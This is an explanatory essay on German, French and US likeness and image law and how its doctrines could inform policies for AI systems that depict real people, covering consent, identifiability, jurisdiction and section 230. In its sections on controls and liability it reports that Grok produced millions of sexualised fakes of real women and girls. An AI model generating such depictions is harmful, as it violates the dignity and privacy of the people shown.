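# How German, French and US likeness law can guide AI models asked to depict real people

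## What likeness law protects in Germany, France and the United States

Likeness law governs when someone may show another person's face, use their name or imitate their voice without asking. A likeness here is anything that lets others recognise a real person, such as a photograph, a drawing or a voice on the radio. Germany and France treat control over it as a personality right, which protects a person's dignity, identity and private life and does not work like ownership of a thing. Lawyers in both countries speak of the right to one's own image. The nearest American equivalent is the right of publicity, which is mostly state law. People use it mainly against someone who profits from their identity without permission.

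These laws developed around photography and the popular press. They are now relevant to companies whose AI systems can produce a convincing picture of almost anyone from a typed sentence. Such a company needs a model policy, which sets out in advance which requests its system will carry out. Judges have dealt with much the same problem for more than a century, and three terms recur in their decisions. Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of their likeness. Newsworthiness is the public's legitimate interest in a matter, which can excuse a publisher who shows someone without consent. A public figure is a person whose office, fame or part in an event opens some of their life to public discussion.

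### Germany: a statute in three steps

In 1898, German law contained no right in one's own picture. When Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of the German Empire, died that year, two photographers entered the room where he lay, photographed his body and tried to sell the pictures. His family sued, and the Imperial Court ordered the photographs destroyed because the photographers had entered the house unlawfully. If they had taken the pictures from the road through an open window, the family might have had no case.

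*The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (Whitman, 2004) mentions earlier disputes over a woman in a bathing suit and a photograph in a hair-dye advertisement, but the Bismarck affair was the one that caught the public's imagination. In response, the legislature passed the Kunsturhebergesetz (KUG) in 1907, a law on copyright in works of fine art and photography (*Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie*). Later legislation replaced most of that copyright law, but Sections 22 and 23, which cover the people in the pictures, are still in force. German lawyers apply them in order.

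Under the basic rule in Section 22, anyone who wants to distribute a person's picture or display it in public needs that person's consent. If the person was paid to pose, the law presumes consent in case of doubt. For ten years after the person's death, the relatives decide whether to consent. The rule does not cover making a picture, but according to guidance from the adult education centre vhs Leipzig (2026), taking a photograph can still infringe the wider personality right, at least where the photographer means to publish it. According to the same guidance, "distributing" is broader here than in copyright law, since it includes passing a photo on in private.

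Section 23(1) then lists four kinds of picture that need no consent:

- pictures from the sphere of contemporary history, which is where most news photographs belong;
- pictures of a landscape or other place in which people appear only incidentally;
- pictures of assemblies, processions and similar events;
- pictures that nobody commissioned and whose display serves a higher interest of art.

The courts can read these exceptions narrowly. *An EU and Civil Law Perspective on Merchandising* (Armbrüster, 2020) describes a case in which a publisher illustrated a story about a footballer's stolen wallet with a photograph of him at the beach. A woman in a bikini was recognisable in the background. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that publishing her image was unlawful. The exception for incidental people did not apply, because the beach was not the subject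 of the picture. The exception for contemporary history did not apply either, because she had no part in the footballer's story.

The last step, section 23(2), withdraws an exception if publication would injure a legitimate interest of the person shown or, if that person has died, of their relatives. A photograph of a minister speaking at a rally easily qualifies for an exception under section 23(1), but would probably lose it under section 23(2) if used to advertise shoes.

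Applying this scheme takes more judgment than its flowchart-like structure suggests, though that structure makes it attractive to anyone drafting rules for a machine. Armbrüster points out that courts must still assess each case carefully despite the statutory list, and judges already do much of that weighing when they ask whether a picture belongs to contemporary history at all. Mistakes can also lead to criminal penalties. According to lexmea's *§ 33 KunstUrhG*, the criminal provision of the same statute, someone who distributes or displays a picture in breach of sections 22 and 23 risks a fine or up to a year in prison, though prosecutors act only if the injured person asks them to.

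A general personality right supplements the KUG. German courts derive it from Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, which protects human dignity, and Article 2(1), which protects the free development of one's personality. The KUG covers only pictures, so a claim over an imitated voice has to rest on this wider right. Article 5(1) gives press freedom constitutional rank as well, and neither right automatically prevails.

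The idea of "personality" is older than the constitution. Whitman traces it to nineteenth-century jurists who drew on Kant and Hegel and combined the Roman law of insult with artists' rights in their work. They saw a free person as above all someone who could shape a self, which included controlling one's image. The Civil Code of 1900 contained no general right of personality, and the courts established one only in the 1950s. Whitman disputes the usual textbook account that this right was a reaction to Nazism, because the standard commentary on the Code had already argued for such a right in the early 1940s, though only for those whom the regime counted as members of the *Volk*.

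### France: an image right that judges built

French likeness law also begins with a deathbed case. After the famous tragic actress Rachel died in 1858, her family went to court over a portrait that showed her dead. On 16 June 1858 the civil court in Paris held that nobody may publish the features of a person on their deathbed without the family's express consent, however famous the person had been. The judges called this right absolute but based it on respect for the family's grief. The ruling therefore protected the survivors' feelings and did not settle what right living people have over their own pictures.

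An 1867 French case concerned photographs of Alexandre Dumas, the author of *The Three Musketeers*, posing with his lover, the American actress Adah Isaacs Menken. The photographer had registered his copyright and sold the prints widely. Dumas admitted in court that he had sold the rights. According to Whitman, the Paris appeal court still decided for Dumas, reasoning that a person who had for a moment forgotten his dignity could withdraw his consent, and the photographer had to sell the rights back to him.

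Ten years later, in 1877, a French court ruled on a false nude by the painter Ingres. He liked to sketch his society sitters nude before painting them clothed. They would not pose nude, so he hired models of similar build and put the sitters' recognisable heads on the models' bodies. After his death, one of these drawings, of a Madame Moitessier, came up for sale, and her husband sued. The court left ownership with Ingres's successors but ordered the dealer who held the drawing to sell it to the husband. False nudes of real women are therefore one of the older problems in French image law, although the right the court enforced was the husband's.

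The French parliament added a general provision only in 1970, as Article 9 of the Civil Code. Its first sentence gives everyone the right to respect for their private life, and its second lets judges order seizures and other measures to stop an intrusion. The article does not mention pictures. Judges developed the right to one's image from it and from older cases, and they balance that right against freedom of expression in each case. French law has no list of exceptions like the one in section 23 of the KUG, so readers have to look for them in court decisions.

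One such decision concerned photographs of Kate Middleton sunbathing topless at a secluded house, taken with a telephoto lens and printed by the magazine *Closer* in 2012. Armbrüster reports that the court applied Article 9 together with Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect private life and free expression respectively. It found that the photographs showed an intimate moment of no general interest and gave the magazine 24 hours to hand over the originals, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. Free expression prevailed in a 2015 case, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that French judges had violated Article 10 by holding *Paris Match* liable for revealing the existence of the Prince of Monaco's son. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, explains that French criminal law has a separate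 offence for fabricated images, which lawmakers extended to AI-generated content in 2024.

### The United States: from a flour advertisement to fifty state laws

In the 1880s, cheap portable cameras let amateurs photograph strangers in the street, and newspapers and advertisers increasingly wanted the pictures. In 1890, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that the law should let people stop unwanted publicity about themselves, and that the simplest case was a private individual who does not want a portrait made public.

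In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, who had found her photograph on advertisements for flour. It held that the state's common law (the law that judges make through their decisions) contained no right of privacy and that any remedy had to come from the legislature. After a public outcry, the legislature made it both a civil wrong and a crime in 1903 to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. In Georgia, the state's Supreme Court recognised a right of privacy in 1905 without waiting for a statute, after an insurance company used Paolo Pavesich's photograph in an advertisement. American law in this area has come from both statutes and court decisions ever since.

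In *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn*, Rothman (2019) went through the court files of *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a 1953 federal case, and found a dispute between two companies that sold gum with baseball cards. Both had contracts with the same players, and Haelan wanted to enforce its exclusive ones. No player took part in the case, and nobody doubted that the companies needed the players' permission, which New York's privacy statute already required. These findings contradict the usual history, in which the right of publicity began only with this case, when judges invented it because privacy law protected hurt feelings and did nothing for celebrities whose only loss was money.

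Topps argued in its defence that a player's contract was only a promise not to sue for invasion of privacy, so Haelan had received nothing it could enforce against a rival. In reply, Judge Jerome Frank introduced the idea that, apart from privacy, "a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph", which he could transfer outright to a company. But a federal court had no power to create New York law, and New York's own courts later refused to recognise any such right beyond the 1903 statute. The phrase "right of publicity" still spread, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court, in its only decision on the subject, treated the right as a kind of intellectual property.

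*Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) finds that almost every US state gives living people some claim over unauthorised use of their identity and that none has rejected one, but the scope of the claim varies by state. California's common law lets people sue anyone who uses their identity without consent, gains an advantage from it, "commercially or otherwise", and causes them injury. New York's statute is still limited to advertising and trade. Tennessee rewrote its law in 2024 to address AI imitation. It now covers anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, and anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness without authorisation. Someone who makes a fake video of a real person and posts it for fun, without charging for it, could therefore be liable in Tennessee but quite possibly not in New York.

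The First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, limits all these laws. Goodyear (2026) notes in *Kodak to Deepfakes* that courts use several tests to weigh free speech against the right of publicity. This makes American outcomes hard to predict, even within one state.

### How far the contrast of dignity and property holds

Comparisons of these systems often reduce the difference to Europeans protecting a person's dignity and Americans protecting a valuable asset. A drafter who accepted this would write one policy against humiliating depictions and a different one against depictions that deprive the person of licence fees.

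Rothman shows that early American privacy cases were mostly about pictures in advertisements, and that well-known people won such cases and recovered money. The actress Felicite Skiff Riddle, for example, received $3,000 in 1908, about $75,000 in today's money. By Rothman's account, the old right of privacy lacked only transferability, meaning that its holder could not sell it to someone else. Her evidence about *Haelan* is strong because it comes from the trial record and the judges' own papers. Still, the early privacy-like right had features of property, as Lemley (2019) observed in a review of her book and as Rothman herself accepts. Goodyear, who would like to see the right's concern for dignity restored, concedes that the prevailing view now treats the right as intellectual property.

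European likeness law also mixes personal and commercial interests. Section 22 of the KUG presumes that a person paid to be depicted has consented, which shows that the German legislature had considered a market in likenesses from the start. In the 1990s a company produced a musical about Marlene Dietrich soon after her death, registered "Marlene" as a trade mark and sold the right to use her name and picture to advertisers, including Fiat. The first court refused her daughter compensation because it held that personality rights after death protected only non-material interests. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in 1999 and held that the commercial part of the right passes to the heirs. *Personality and Patrimony*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, describes French and German courts as beginning to grant celebrities a quasi-property right, with results close to those in the United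 States.

Whitman contrasts European dignity with American liberty, by which he means above all freedom from the state. People often cite him for a different contrast, but this one works better here because it helps explain why American courts allow so much more speech about real people.

Two practical differences remain. The first is whether people can permanently transfer their rights. Dumas could undo his sale because French judges would not let a man part with his dignity for good, whereas Tennessee's statute makes rights in name, voice and likeness freely assignable. The second is whether publication requires consent by default. A German publisher needs consent unless an exception applies, while an American one is free to publish unless the person can make out a claim, which in some states requires a commercial use. Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right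 to One's Own Image*, concludes that both traditions guard against the unauthorised appropriation of identity and that European law protects more broadly, especially for posts on social media. A policy for AI models with users in all three countries therefore has to cover both injury to dignity and commercial exploitation everywhere. The countries differ mostly in which uses are lawful without consent.

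### What a model policy is and where it acts

A model policy consists of the written rules, training and filters that determine what an AI system will produce. By "policy", people usually mean the written rules, which state, for example, that the system may draw a cartoon of a head of government but may not undress anyone in an image. These rules affect the system's behaviour only if engineers build them into the product. Engineers can do this in several places, each of which misses different cases.

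Training changes the model more deeply than the other methods. Developers can leave certain pictures or captions out of the training data so that the model never learns what a given person looks like. They can also train it on many requests paired with the responses they want, until it tends to refuse one kind of request and fulfil another. Because this is only a tendency, the model may refuse a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one, or fulfil a forbidden one that is worded unusually.

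A prompt filter is a separate program that checks the request before the model starts work. It can catch a name on a list or an instruction to remove someone's clothes, but it is less reliable when a user describes a senator without naming her or uploads a photograph of a classmate. An output filter checks the finished picture or recording, so it can stop a nude or a well-known face that the prompt did not suggest. It cannot distinguish satire from fraud unless it also receives the conversation, because the same image may be used for either.

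Product features that record consent add a fact that neither the prompt nor the picture contains. A service may ask people to enrol their own face or voice and choose who can use it, or the company may make agreements beforehand. Rothman reports that YouTube got permission from Charlie Puth, John Legend, Sia and other singers before it offered imitations of their voices in Dream Track, a song generator it has been testing. Grok, the system that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had little protection at any of these points, which let users undress people in photographs. By early 2026, Goodyear writes, they had done this to classmates, colleagues and celebrities, and the sexualised fakes ran into the millions.

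Each of these controls can mistakenly let the system produce a depiction that the rule forbids (a false allow) or block one that the rule permits, such as a caricature of a president (a false block). Tightening a filter generally reduces false allows but increases false blocks, and users seldom have anyone to appeal to when a request is wrongly blocked.

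## Which parts of publishing law fit a system that generates images

Courts usually rule on a picture after someone has published it. The judges can consider the picture itself, its caption, who saw it and how it affected the person shown. A model has only a typed request, the earlier conversation and perhaps an uploaded photograph. It has to respond before the picture exists, and the user may never show the result to anyone. How much of a country's likeness law can guide a model therefore depends first on which act that law regulates.

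### Making a picture and publishing it

Section 22 of the KUG does not cover making a picture, so someone in Germany who asks a model for a picture of a neighbour and keeps it private has not broken that section. The neighbour may still have a claim under the general personality right. *Fall 21*, a Universität Würzburg teaching case for law students, treats this right as a fallback for situations that no more specific rule covers.

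DFJV's *Leitfaden Fotorecht*, an older guide for German journalists, gives a reason for protecting people as soon as a picture is taken. Anyone with a phone can take a picture and send it on, and the person in it can then hardly keep it from a vast audience. The guide advises journalists to take only pictures that the subject agrees to or that they could lawfully publish without consent. In effect, journalists who follow this advice apply the test for publication when they take the picture. A policy for an image model could apply the same test when an image is generated, but it would block some pictures that nobody meant to publish.

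The company's legal position is less clear. Under the vhs Leipzig guidance, passing a photo to even one other person in private counts as distribution. If that is right, a company that returns a finished picture to its user is arguably distributing it.

French courts apply the right to one's image to taking and keeping a picture as well as publishing it, and the Penal Code separately punishes photographing someone in a private place without consent. These rules are designed for a real person in front of a camera, however, and a generated picture doesn't record a real event. The closest provision is Article 226-8 of the Penal Code, which makes it an offence to publish fabricated images. Benabou quotes its 2024 wording, which covers anyone who brings AI-generated images or words of a person "to the attention of the public or a third party" without consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious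 or expressly mentioned. The offence requires at least one recipient, so French law covers the making of photographs more clearly than the making of fakes.

American claims mostly depend on unauthorised use. Ginsburg and Austin (2025), in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, imagine a fan who makes a fake recording of Elvis Presley singing Italian opera arias. Such a recording may be good fun in private but become offensive or dangerous once it spreads. They consider American protection against digital replicas scant at best, while Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, thinks it is broader than people assume. On either view, it is hard to bring a claim over a picture that never leaves its maker's computer.

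Minnesota has departed from this pattern with a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make a real person appear naked. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies to the company that supplies the tool. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that a provider can owe up to $500,000 if someone uses its technology this way. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country.

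### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the European Union, governs the "processing" of personal data, whether or not the data is published. Processing means almost any operation on information about an identifiable living person, including collecting, storing and altering it.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks a model to put him in a police uniform. The company receives the photograph, stores it, alters it and sends back the result, and each step counts as processing under the GDPR. The output is also personal data, because it relates to the colleague even though it is false. The GDPR exempts a user who acts for purely personal or household purposes, but not the company that provides the means. The company therefore needs a legal basis. Without the colleague's consent, it would probably have to rely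 on "legitimate interests" and weigh its own and the user's interests against his. Data protection law thus requires this balancing when the model makes the picture, before anyone publishes it.

How the GDPR fits with older image law is still disputed. Article 85 tells member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and art. Five years after the regulation took effect, Bienemann's *Das Kunsturhebergesetz und die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* still found no legal clarity in Germany. It argued that sections 22 and 23 of the KUG are a reconciliation of the kind Article 85 permits and remain fully applicable. If this is right, German publishers can keep using the familiar exceptions. A company that generates images gains less, because those sections don't regulate making a picture, and so don't permit it either. The GDPR requires such a company to justify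 the processing, but offers little guidance on whether a caricature or a news illustration is justification enough.

### Whether to borrow from the law at all

The main reason for a company to draw on this law, rather than write its rules from first principles, is that courts have already found distinctions its policy team would otherwise have to discover through its own mistakes. In March 2026 *Wired* reported that the writing software Grammarly offered to edit users' text "in the style" of named journalists and scholars who had not agreed to it. One of them, Julia Angwin, became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit. Rothman thinks existing law can deal with the case. On this view, people should remain free to write in another person's style where nobody is confused about source or endorsement, but using a real person's name to sell a product implies that the person took part. A company could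 adopt this distinction almost unchanged in its rules for image models.

Law also has a public mandate that company policy lacks. Minnesota's legislators passed the nudification ban by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). And a company that ignores the law may be held liable.

The most serious objection to borrowing from publishing law concerns free speech. A company risks a lawsuit if it makes an unlawful picture but loses at most a customer if it refuses a lawful one. It will therefore tend to refuse pictures that are well within the law, and no judge will review those refusals. Kosseff warns of a chilling effect, and adds that nobody has settled whether the free speech rights at stake when a model produces something belong to the company, the person who typed the prompt, or the person who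 receives the result. But the pressure to refuse comes from liability, and a company would feel it just as much if it wrote its own rules. Borrowed rules at least include exceptions as well as prohibitions, provided the drafter copies both.

A second objection is that legal tests rely on facts a model does not have, such as whether a person consented or what article a picture will illustrate. That is a good reason to choose doctrines selectively, but it may be a weak defence in court. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 case about fraudulent investment advertisements, Meta pointed out that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the judge's reasoning superficial because it skips the question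 of when a machine can be said to know something. The criticism seems fair, but a company can hardly count on other judges sharing it.

Press law was designed for newspapers, whose editors and lawyers choose a limited number of pictures, and its standards can seem excessive for a birthday card. Yet amateurs with an image generator can do damage on a scale no newspaper could match. Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to an estimate quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Because press law can be too strict for a private joke and much too slow for mass abuse, a drafter has to examine it one doctrine at a time.

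### Four criteria for choosing doctrines

A legal test is a good candidate for a model policy if it meets four criteria.

1. The model can decide the test from what it sees: the prompt, any uploads, the conversation and whatever the product records about consent.
2. The test still makes sense before publication. A test that depends on how an audience reacted does not.
3. Someone can undo an error. A user who meets a wrong refusal can rephrase or use another tool, but a picture that has spread may be impossible to recall. One woman, whose testimony appears in a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), had never taken a nude photograph of herself and said that convincing ones were now online "for forever". Where only one kind of error is permanent, the rule should lean against that kind.
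4. The rule does not depend on one country's constitution. Otherwise a company would be applying, say, the American balance between speech and reputation to people who never accepted it.

A prohibition on undressing real people in images and the German exception for pictures from the sphere of contemporary history show how the criteria work at opposite ends of the range.

| Criterion | Prohibition on undressing a real person | Exception for contemporary history |
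|---|---|---|
| Decidable from what the model sees | Mostly. The instruction and the photograph reveal the request, but not whether the person consented | Seldom. The answer can depend on the story that the picture accompanies |
| Sensible before publication | Yes. The first copy can already do harm | In part. The model may know the event but not the use |
| Someone can undo an error | A wrong refusal, yes. A leaked image, usually no | Often, through a correction, unless people take the picture for real evidence |
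| Independent of one constitution | Largely, though a First Amendment challenge is pending in Minnesota | No. German judges weigh press freedom against personality under the Basic Law |

The prohibition can go into a policy as a nearly fixed rule, though consent is its weak point. A company that refuses every such request doesn't have to verify consent, but it also turns away adults who really did agree. That seems acceptable given how one-sided the third criterion is here.

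The exception for contemporary history does not transfer in the same way, because it depends on the story a picture accompanies. In the German case of the woman on the beach, a story about a footballer's stolen wallet did not justify showing her, though a story about her own part in a public event might have. A model asked only for a beach scene cannot tell which kind of story the image will accompany. It would need a simpler test based on facts the user can supply, and that test will sometimes give a different answer from the court's.

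### Whose law applies

Suppose a user in Texas asks a Californian company with servers in Ireland for a fake video of an actress who lives in Paris, then posts it online. Wherever the servers are, the GDPR covers a company that processes data as part of the activities of an EU establishment. It also covers a company outside the EU that offers services to people there. The EU's AI Act has a similar reach, as Treppoz (2026) explains in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*. It applies to foreign providers that put a system on the EU market or whose system's output is used in the EU.

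If the actress sues, she must first find a court that can hear the case. Under EU rules she can sue defendants where they live or where the harm occurred. For printed newspapers, a court in a country that had received only some of the copies could award damages only for the harm done there. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that victims of online publications can claim for the whole damage in the member state where they have the centre of their interests, which is usually where they live. These rules do not bind a French court when the defendant is American, but Treppoz expects French rules to give it jurisdiction too, since most countries let victims sue where a wrong took place.

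That court must then decide which country's law to apply. The EU's common rules for making this choice cover most civil wrongs but exclude privacy and personality rights. In a 1988 French case, a newspaper had printed unauthorised pictures of Farah Diba, the last wife of the Shah of Iran, and argued that Iranian law gave her no right to object. France's highest civil court applied French law because the wrong had taken place in France. French precedent doesn't clearly establish where an online wrong takes place, though a 2022 draft code would use the victim's centre of interests. In Italy, the law of a person's country of nationality determines whether they have a personality right. German courts apply the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the victim chooses the law of the place where the harm occurred.

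The actress could therefore quite possibly sue at home under French law and obtain an order to remove the video worldwide. Treppoz thinks the order might be weak if she needed an American court to enforce it.

American courts are no easier to predict. In a reply to Treppoz under the same title, Dinwoodie (2026) writes that "choice of law in publicity cases is really a mess". Several courts have looked to the law of the plaintiff's home, which resembles the European trend, but he warns against treating this as agreement. Many of those cases concerned the estates of dead celebrities, where applying one law to all the property is convenient. He adds that no basic international norms exist for a person's image, whereas copyright lawyers in the 1990s could build on international treaties.

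A company with users worldwide has roughly three ways to respond. The most cautious is to apply the strictest law to everyone. Because no single law is the strictest on every point, the company would have to combine Germany's default of consent with Tennessee's liability for tools and Minnesota's ban. Users in Ohio would then lose pictures that Ohio law doesn't prohibit.

The company could instead follow the law of the user's location. xAI did something similar in Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok in that state before the court ruled on its request to suspend the law. This approach respects each legislature's choices. But users can disguise their location, and the approach considers the user when it should consider the person depicted, since a user's location in Texas does not protect the company from a claim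 in Paris.

The third possibility is a single company standard, which is easier to explain and to test. No legislature has approved it, and it cannot override local law. It still seems the best starting point if the company builds it from doctrines that meet the fourth criterion, adds local restrictions where a statute requires them, and discloses which rules are its own choice. The strict rule should apply everywhere to requests that could do permanent harm, because the picture will not stay in the country where it was made.

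### Who is liable for the picture

The user's position is more settled. People who unlawfully publish a likeness are liable under the ordinary rules, even if they used a model to make it. AI companies have begun to rely on this. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time defending itself against lawsuits that blame the company. xAI's lawsuit and those against it could both succeed, since a court can hold more than one party responsible for the same injury.

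One of the suits against xAI, a proposed class action filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the company failed to build safeguards against sexual deepfakes although it knew the danger to women and girls (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). According to KQED, a plaintiff from Ohio says that she posted a photo on 1 January and that Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions within two days. Law360 reports that a federal judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The influencer Ashley St. Clair brought her own suit in New York. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* discusses her suit as a possible route to liability for a defective product. On that theory, a company is liable for a badly designed generator, whoever was using it.

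The largest open question in the United States is whether section 230 of the Communications Decency Act covers images that a service's own model generates. This 1996 federal statute shields online services from liability for content that others provide, such as a fake photograph that a user uploads to a social network. If the network's own model made the photograph at the user's request, the content may no longer count as provided by someone else. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, frames the issue as whether the model creates the content or merely hosts it.

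Two rulings by the same Californian judge on 24 March 2026 fall on either side of that line. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to write text and produce images for the scammers. The judge refused Meta section 230 protection because, on those facts, Meta had partly created the false statements itself. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to suggest that they endorsed certain investments, and the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because the scammers alone had decided to use the likenesses. On this reasoning, a person whose face appears in a fake advertisement would have a better case against the company that generated the picture than against the one that circulated it.

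*Bouck* is weak support for a general rule. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and other courts need not follow him, as the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. In June he dismissed the case after all, because if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the claim belonged under federal securities law. That obstacle would not arise in an ordinary dispute over someone's face.

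Section 230 immunity has an exception for intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether it includes likeness claims based on state publicity rights. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit held that it does and let a newsreader sue over the use of her picture in advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law.

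In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also held that section 230 is a defence against liability and gives no immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) sharply criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, a post on the blog Techdirt, because he thinks the statute's chief value was in ending weak cases early. An AI company may now have to pay for much more of a lawsuit before it wins on section 230.

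Minnesota's ban is in force while xAI's constitutional challenge continues. On 4 September 2026, the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested to him that the company did not fear irreparable harm. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* that the US Justice Department had backed xAI. The free speech specialist Ashkhen Kazaryan told the journalist Niamh Rowe that, without federal legislation, the wider uncertainty over section 230 would last until the Supreme Court took a case, which she thought would take another two to four years. A policy written in the meantime should not rely on section 230 immunity.

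## Deciding whether a request depicts an identifiable person

Consent and newsworthiness matter only if a picture or recording shows a particular person. Nobody has a claim over a picture of "a tired nurse on a night bus", but a colleague of the user may have one if the user attaches her photograph and asks for the nurse to have her face. Courts in Germany, France and the United States differ on when a person counts as identifiable. The test a policy adopts determines how many real people it will miss and how many harmless pictures it will delay.

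### Recognition by acquaintances in Germany

German courts treat a person as identifiable if acquaintances could recognise them, even if the general public could not. Acquaintances may need to see very little of the face. In September 2021 the news site Bild.de showed a policeman raising his baton against a pharmacist, with a bar over the policeman's eyes. In *Zulässigkeit identifizierender Berichterstattung über Schlagstockeinsatz eines Polizeibeamten* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024), the Federal Court of Justice accepted that colleagues and friends could still identify him from his hair, beard, head shape, features and build, together with the town named in the article. He also won on the separate question of whether Bild could publish the picture anyway.

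According to *Keine Rechtsverletzung durch Abbildung von Personen als Beiwerk* (LG München I, 2021), a Munich regional court judgment, a blurred or pixelated picture can still be a likeness if the person has reason to fear that some viewers will know who it is or can easily find out. Words alone can also identify someone. *Persönlichkeitsrecht vs. öffentliches Interesse* (Fischer and Gips, 2026) cites a 2022 ruling under which a combination of details such as origin, occupation and place of work is enough, even without a name.

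This low threshold makes sense because people who aren't famous often care most about what their acquaintances think of them. But it is hard for a model to apply, because the model has no information about those acquaintances.

### Actors and lookalikes

If recognition were always enough, section 22 of the KUG would apply whenever an actor played a real person. The Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a case about *Die Auserwählten*, a feature film about sexual abuse at the Odenwald school, first broadcast in 2014. A former pupil who had helped to expose the abuse turned down the director's idea for the film, but the director made it anyway. The central character, a teenager called Frank Hoffmann, looked somewhat like the former pupil and shared much of his history. The former pupil sued to stop further broadcasts of the scenes with that character.

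Older German decisions treated an actor's performance as a likeness of the real person if the actor's make-up, expression or gestures made that person recognisable. The court adopted a narrower test in *Recht am eigenen Bild und Verletzung des allgemeinen Persönlichkeitsrechts* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2021), under which a portrayal by an actor is the real person's likeness only if it creates a deceptively real impression that the person himself is on screen. A double or a restaged version of a famous photograph can create that impression.

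The judges reasoned that an actor who remains recognisable in a role has his own right to the picture. The right to one's image depends on telling individuals apart, so they saw no room for a second right-holder where nobody would confuse the actor with the person he plays. They also saw no gap in protection, because so many details of the character matched the former pupil's life that he could rely on the general personality right. That right did not yet exist in 1928, when a Berlin court extended the KUG to cover a portrayal. The former pupil still lost, partly because, as Kaiser (2021) notes in *Injunction claim against future broadcasting of scenes from "Die Auserwählten" rejected*, he had spoken openly about the subject himself.

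In February 2022 the same court applied the test to a poster for a show called "Simply the Best – Die Tina Turner Story", in which another singer performed Turner's hits. The poster showed that singer, whose hair and pose recalled Turner's years on stage. The producer argued that the title made clear this was a younger performer in a show about Turner. The court rejected this argument because viewers could take the picture for an old photograph of Turner, and her name in the title made that more likely. To meet the test, it was enough that a significant part of the audience would believe they were looking at her.

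The poster therefore showed Turner's likeness, although she had never posed for it. She still lost, because the KUG's exception for art covered the advertisement. However, Zeitzmann (2022) reports in *Federal Supreme Court rules on tribute show advertisement* that the poster was not allowed to give the false impression that Turner supported the show or took part in it.

On this approach, a realistic generated photograph of Turner on stage is plainly her likeness. A cartoon of her is harder to classify. It deceives nobody, but no actor stands in for her either, so the court's argument about two people claiming the same picture does not apply. A judge might well return to asking whether people recognise her. A drafter should therefore not read the 2021 ruling as permission for every obviously artificial depiction.

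### An imitated voice and a robot in a wig

In the mid-1980s, Bette Midler refused to sing in a television commercial for Ford. Ford's advertising agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), company officials conceded at the trial that Hedwig had been told to imitate Midler. The commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

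In *Midler v. Ford*, a federal appeals court let Midler sue, writing that "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Appeal Court Reinstates Bette Midler Suit Against Ford*). The court stressed that not every imitation of a voice in an advertisement is unlawful. Its ruling covered the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. An imitation good enough for that purpose would probably mislead some listeners, so the result is close to the German one.

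*White v. Samsung* went well beyond deception. Blackman (2013), in *VCR and Wheel of Fortune in 2012*, quotes a judge's description of the advertisement, which showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery next to a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The joke was that by 2012 a robot would have replaced Vanna White, the show's hostess, while people would still be using Samsung's video recorders.

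Nobody could have mistaken the robot in Samsung's advertisement for Vanna White. Alarcon, who dissented in part in *Vanna White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, agreed with the majority that no reasonable jury could call it her "likeness" under California's statute. He and the majority disagreed about the state's common law, which protects identity more broadly. Goodwin (1992) wrote for the majority in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* that Samsung and its agency were trying to "capitalize on White's fame", and the majority let her common-law claim go ahead.

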